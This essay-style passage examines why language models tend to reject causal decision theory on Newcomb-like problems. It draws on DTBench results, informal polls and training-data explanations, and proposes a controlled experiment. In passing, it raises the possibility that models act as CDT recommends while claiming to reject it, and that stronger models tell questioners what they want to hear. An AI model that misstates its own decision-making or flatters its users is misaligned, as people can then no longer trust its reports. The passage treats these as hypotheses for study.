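On DTBench, models with higher skill scores are less likely to give CDT's answers on the attitude questions. The correlation is about 0.8 across all models, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal poll from early 2026, found the same leaning. Seven leading models were asked for their "personal" answer to Newcomb's problem, and all seven one-boxed. ("Thirder" refers to their answer to an unrelated probability puzzle.) The six that also answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke, though Kimi K2.5 did so with little confidence. FDT recommends this combination of answers, and so does EDT if the tickle defence works for the smoking lesion but not for Newcomb's problem.

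The author then reduced the million to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing, and Gemini kept its answer with much less confidence. Claude still one-boxed, arguing that the logical structure was the same and that the temptation to switch was probably a mistake. But with prizes this close, EDT and FDT both recommend switching unless the predictor is almost perfect. DeepSeek and Grok each calculated that two-boxing would earn about $20 more at 99% accuracy, but Grok one-boxed anyway. The author considers Grok's answer more principled, but it seems disconnected from the calculation meant to support it, since none of the three theories recommends one-boxing at that accuracy.

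The poll used very few prompts, and its author acknowledges that the word "personal" may have influenced the answers. Wording mattered in another informal test, in which a Claude Fable model two-boxed when asked only the question, but one-boxed when told to ignore philosophers' consensus and think about its own position. Yet when the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 for the correct decision theory, it named FDT 100 times out of 100, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models from the same family can therefore endorse FDT or reject its best-known recommendation, one-boxing, depending on the question.

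Seven models that agree also don't provide seven independent opinions. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave several models the 2020 survey of professional philosophers. The models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. Shi and Haupt asked seven models to reproduce the views of 277 philosophers. The models made the philosophers' opinions fit together too neatly, partly because they gave specialists in the same area overly similar views. Agreement among models about Newcomb's problem may therefore be another instance of their general tendency to agree.

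### Why do they reject it?

*Better reasoning* is the explanation that would matter most to philosophers. If CDT is mistaken, we might expect models to reject it more often as they get better at reasoning about decisions. But stronger models might merely express a shared leaning more accurately because they understand each question better. DTBench's developers considered this possibility and found that a model's general skill still predicted its attitude to a scenario after they controlled for its skill on that scenario.

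This doesn't rule out the alternatives. Among Anthropic's flagship models, attitude correlates as closely with release date as with skill, so anything that changed steadily from one release to the next would fit the data equally well. Better reasoning also doesn't easily explain why the trend is so much weaker at OpenAI. And DTBench measures the ability to apply both theories, which people who favor either theory can have. Human specialists in decision theory surely have it, and most of them two-box.

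The *training text* could also produce the trend. Much of the writing about these cases online comes from LessWrong, where nearly everyone rejects CDT. When models discuss Newcomb's problem, they often use the forum's vocabulary, such as "Omega" for the predictor. Freeborn found that their answers across philosophy tend to match clusters of views common among "Bayesian rationalists" and effective altruists, groups that overlap heavily with LessWrong's readers. Models may also pick up opinions from text generated by another company's models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that the training data included public text from the internet and synthetic data generated by other models.

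But if models simply repeated this text, weaker models should reject CDT about as often as stronger ones. To explain the trend, we have to suppose either that newer models have learned more of this text, or that stronger models are better at picking out the most detailed writing about a problem. The second explanation would be hard to distinguish from models being persuaded by good arguments.

*Deference* clearly affects some answers, as the Claude Fable model's change of position shows. A model might defer to philosophers, who lean towards two-boxing, or to the person asking. One commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* suspected that models endorse FDT because people who ask about such an obscure theory usually like it. Stronger models may be better at predicting what a questioner wants to hear. That could explain a trend in interviews about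 decision theory, but it is a weaker explanation for answers to multiple-choice questions that don't mention any theory.

The Kimi experiment showed that the training method can change a model's answers. But standard methods push models towards CDT when they play against copies of themselves, and the trend is away from CDT. A member of the DTBench team takes this as evidence that AI companies aren't yet doing much training of this kind. Companies may also reward teams of agents for their joint results, which could favour cooperation. Or the models may behave as CDT recommends while saying that they reject it, as Mallen thought possible. DTBench couldn't detect this, because it records what models say about invented cases, not what they do when something depends on the choice.

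These explanations are compatible, and comparing existing models can't separate them, because the models' skill, text and training all changed together. A better experiment would train small models that differ in one respect at a time. Some would learn from text with all discussion of Newcomb-like problems removed, including discussion written by other models. Within each group, some would get extra training in mathematics or programming, and some would work with copies of themselves for either individual or shared rewards. The researchers would then give all the models new dilemmas in unfamiliar language, sometimes adding that most experts favour a randomly chosen answer.

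| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Extra training in mathematics makes models reject CDT more often, even without the text |
| Training text | The leaning disappears when the text is left out, and reverses when pro-CDT text replaces it |
| Deference | Answers follow whichever majority the prompt mentions |
| Training method | Answers depend on whether the rewards were individual or shared |

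The filtering would be difficult, because ordinary writing about voting, loyalty and keeping promises contains some of the same arguments. Small models may also reason too poorly to show any effect of skill. Researchers could partly avoid both problems by starting from a strong existing model and fine-tuning copies of it on equal amounts of text for each side. If the copies still converged on one answer, the amount of text could hardly be the reason.

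Researchers who poll language models should also read the models' reasoning. The models in the early-2026 poll mostly gave arguments that philosophers and forum users had already made, and learning that a machine finds those arguments convincing adds little. A new argument from a model would be more useful, because people on both sides could assess it without trusting the model.
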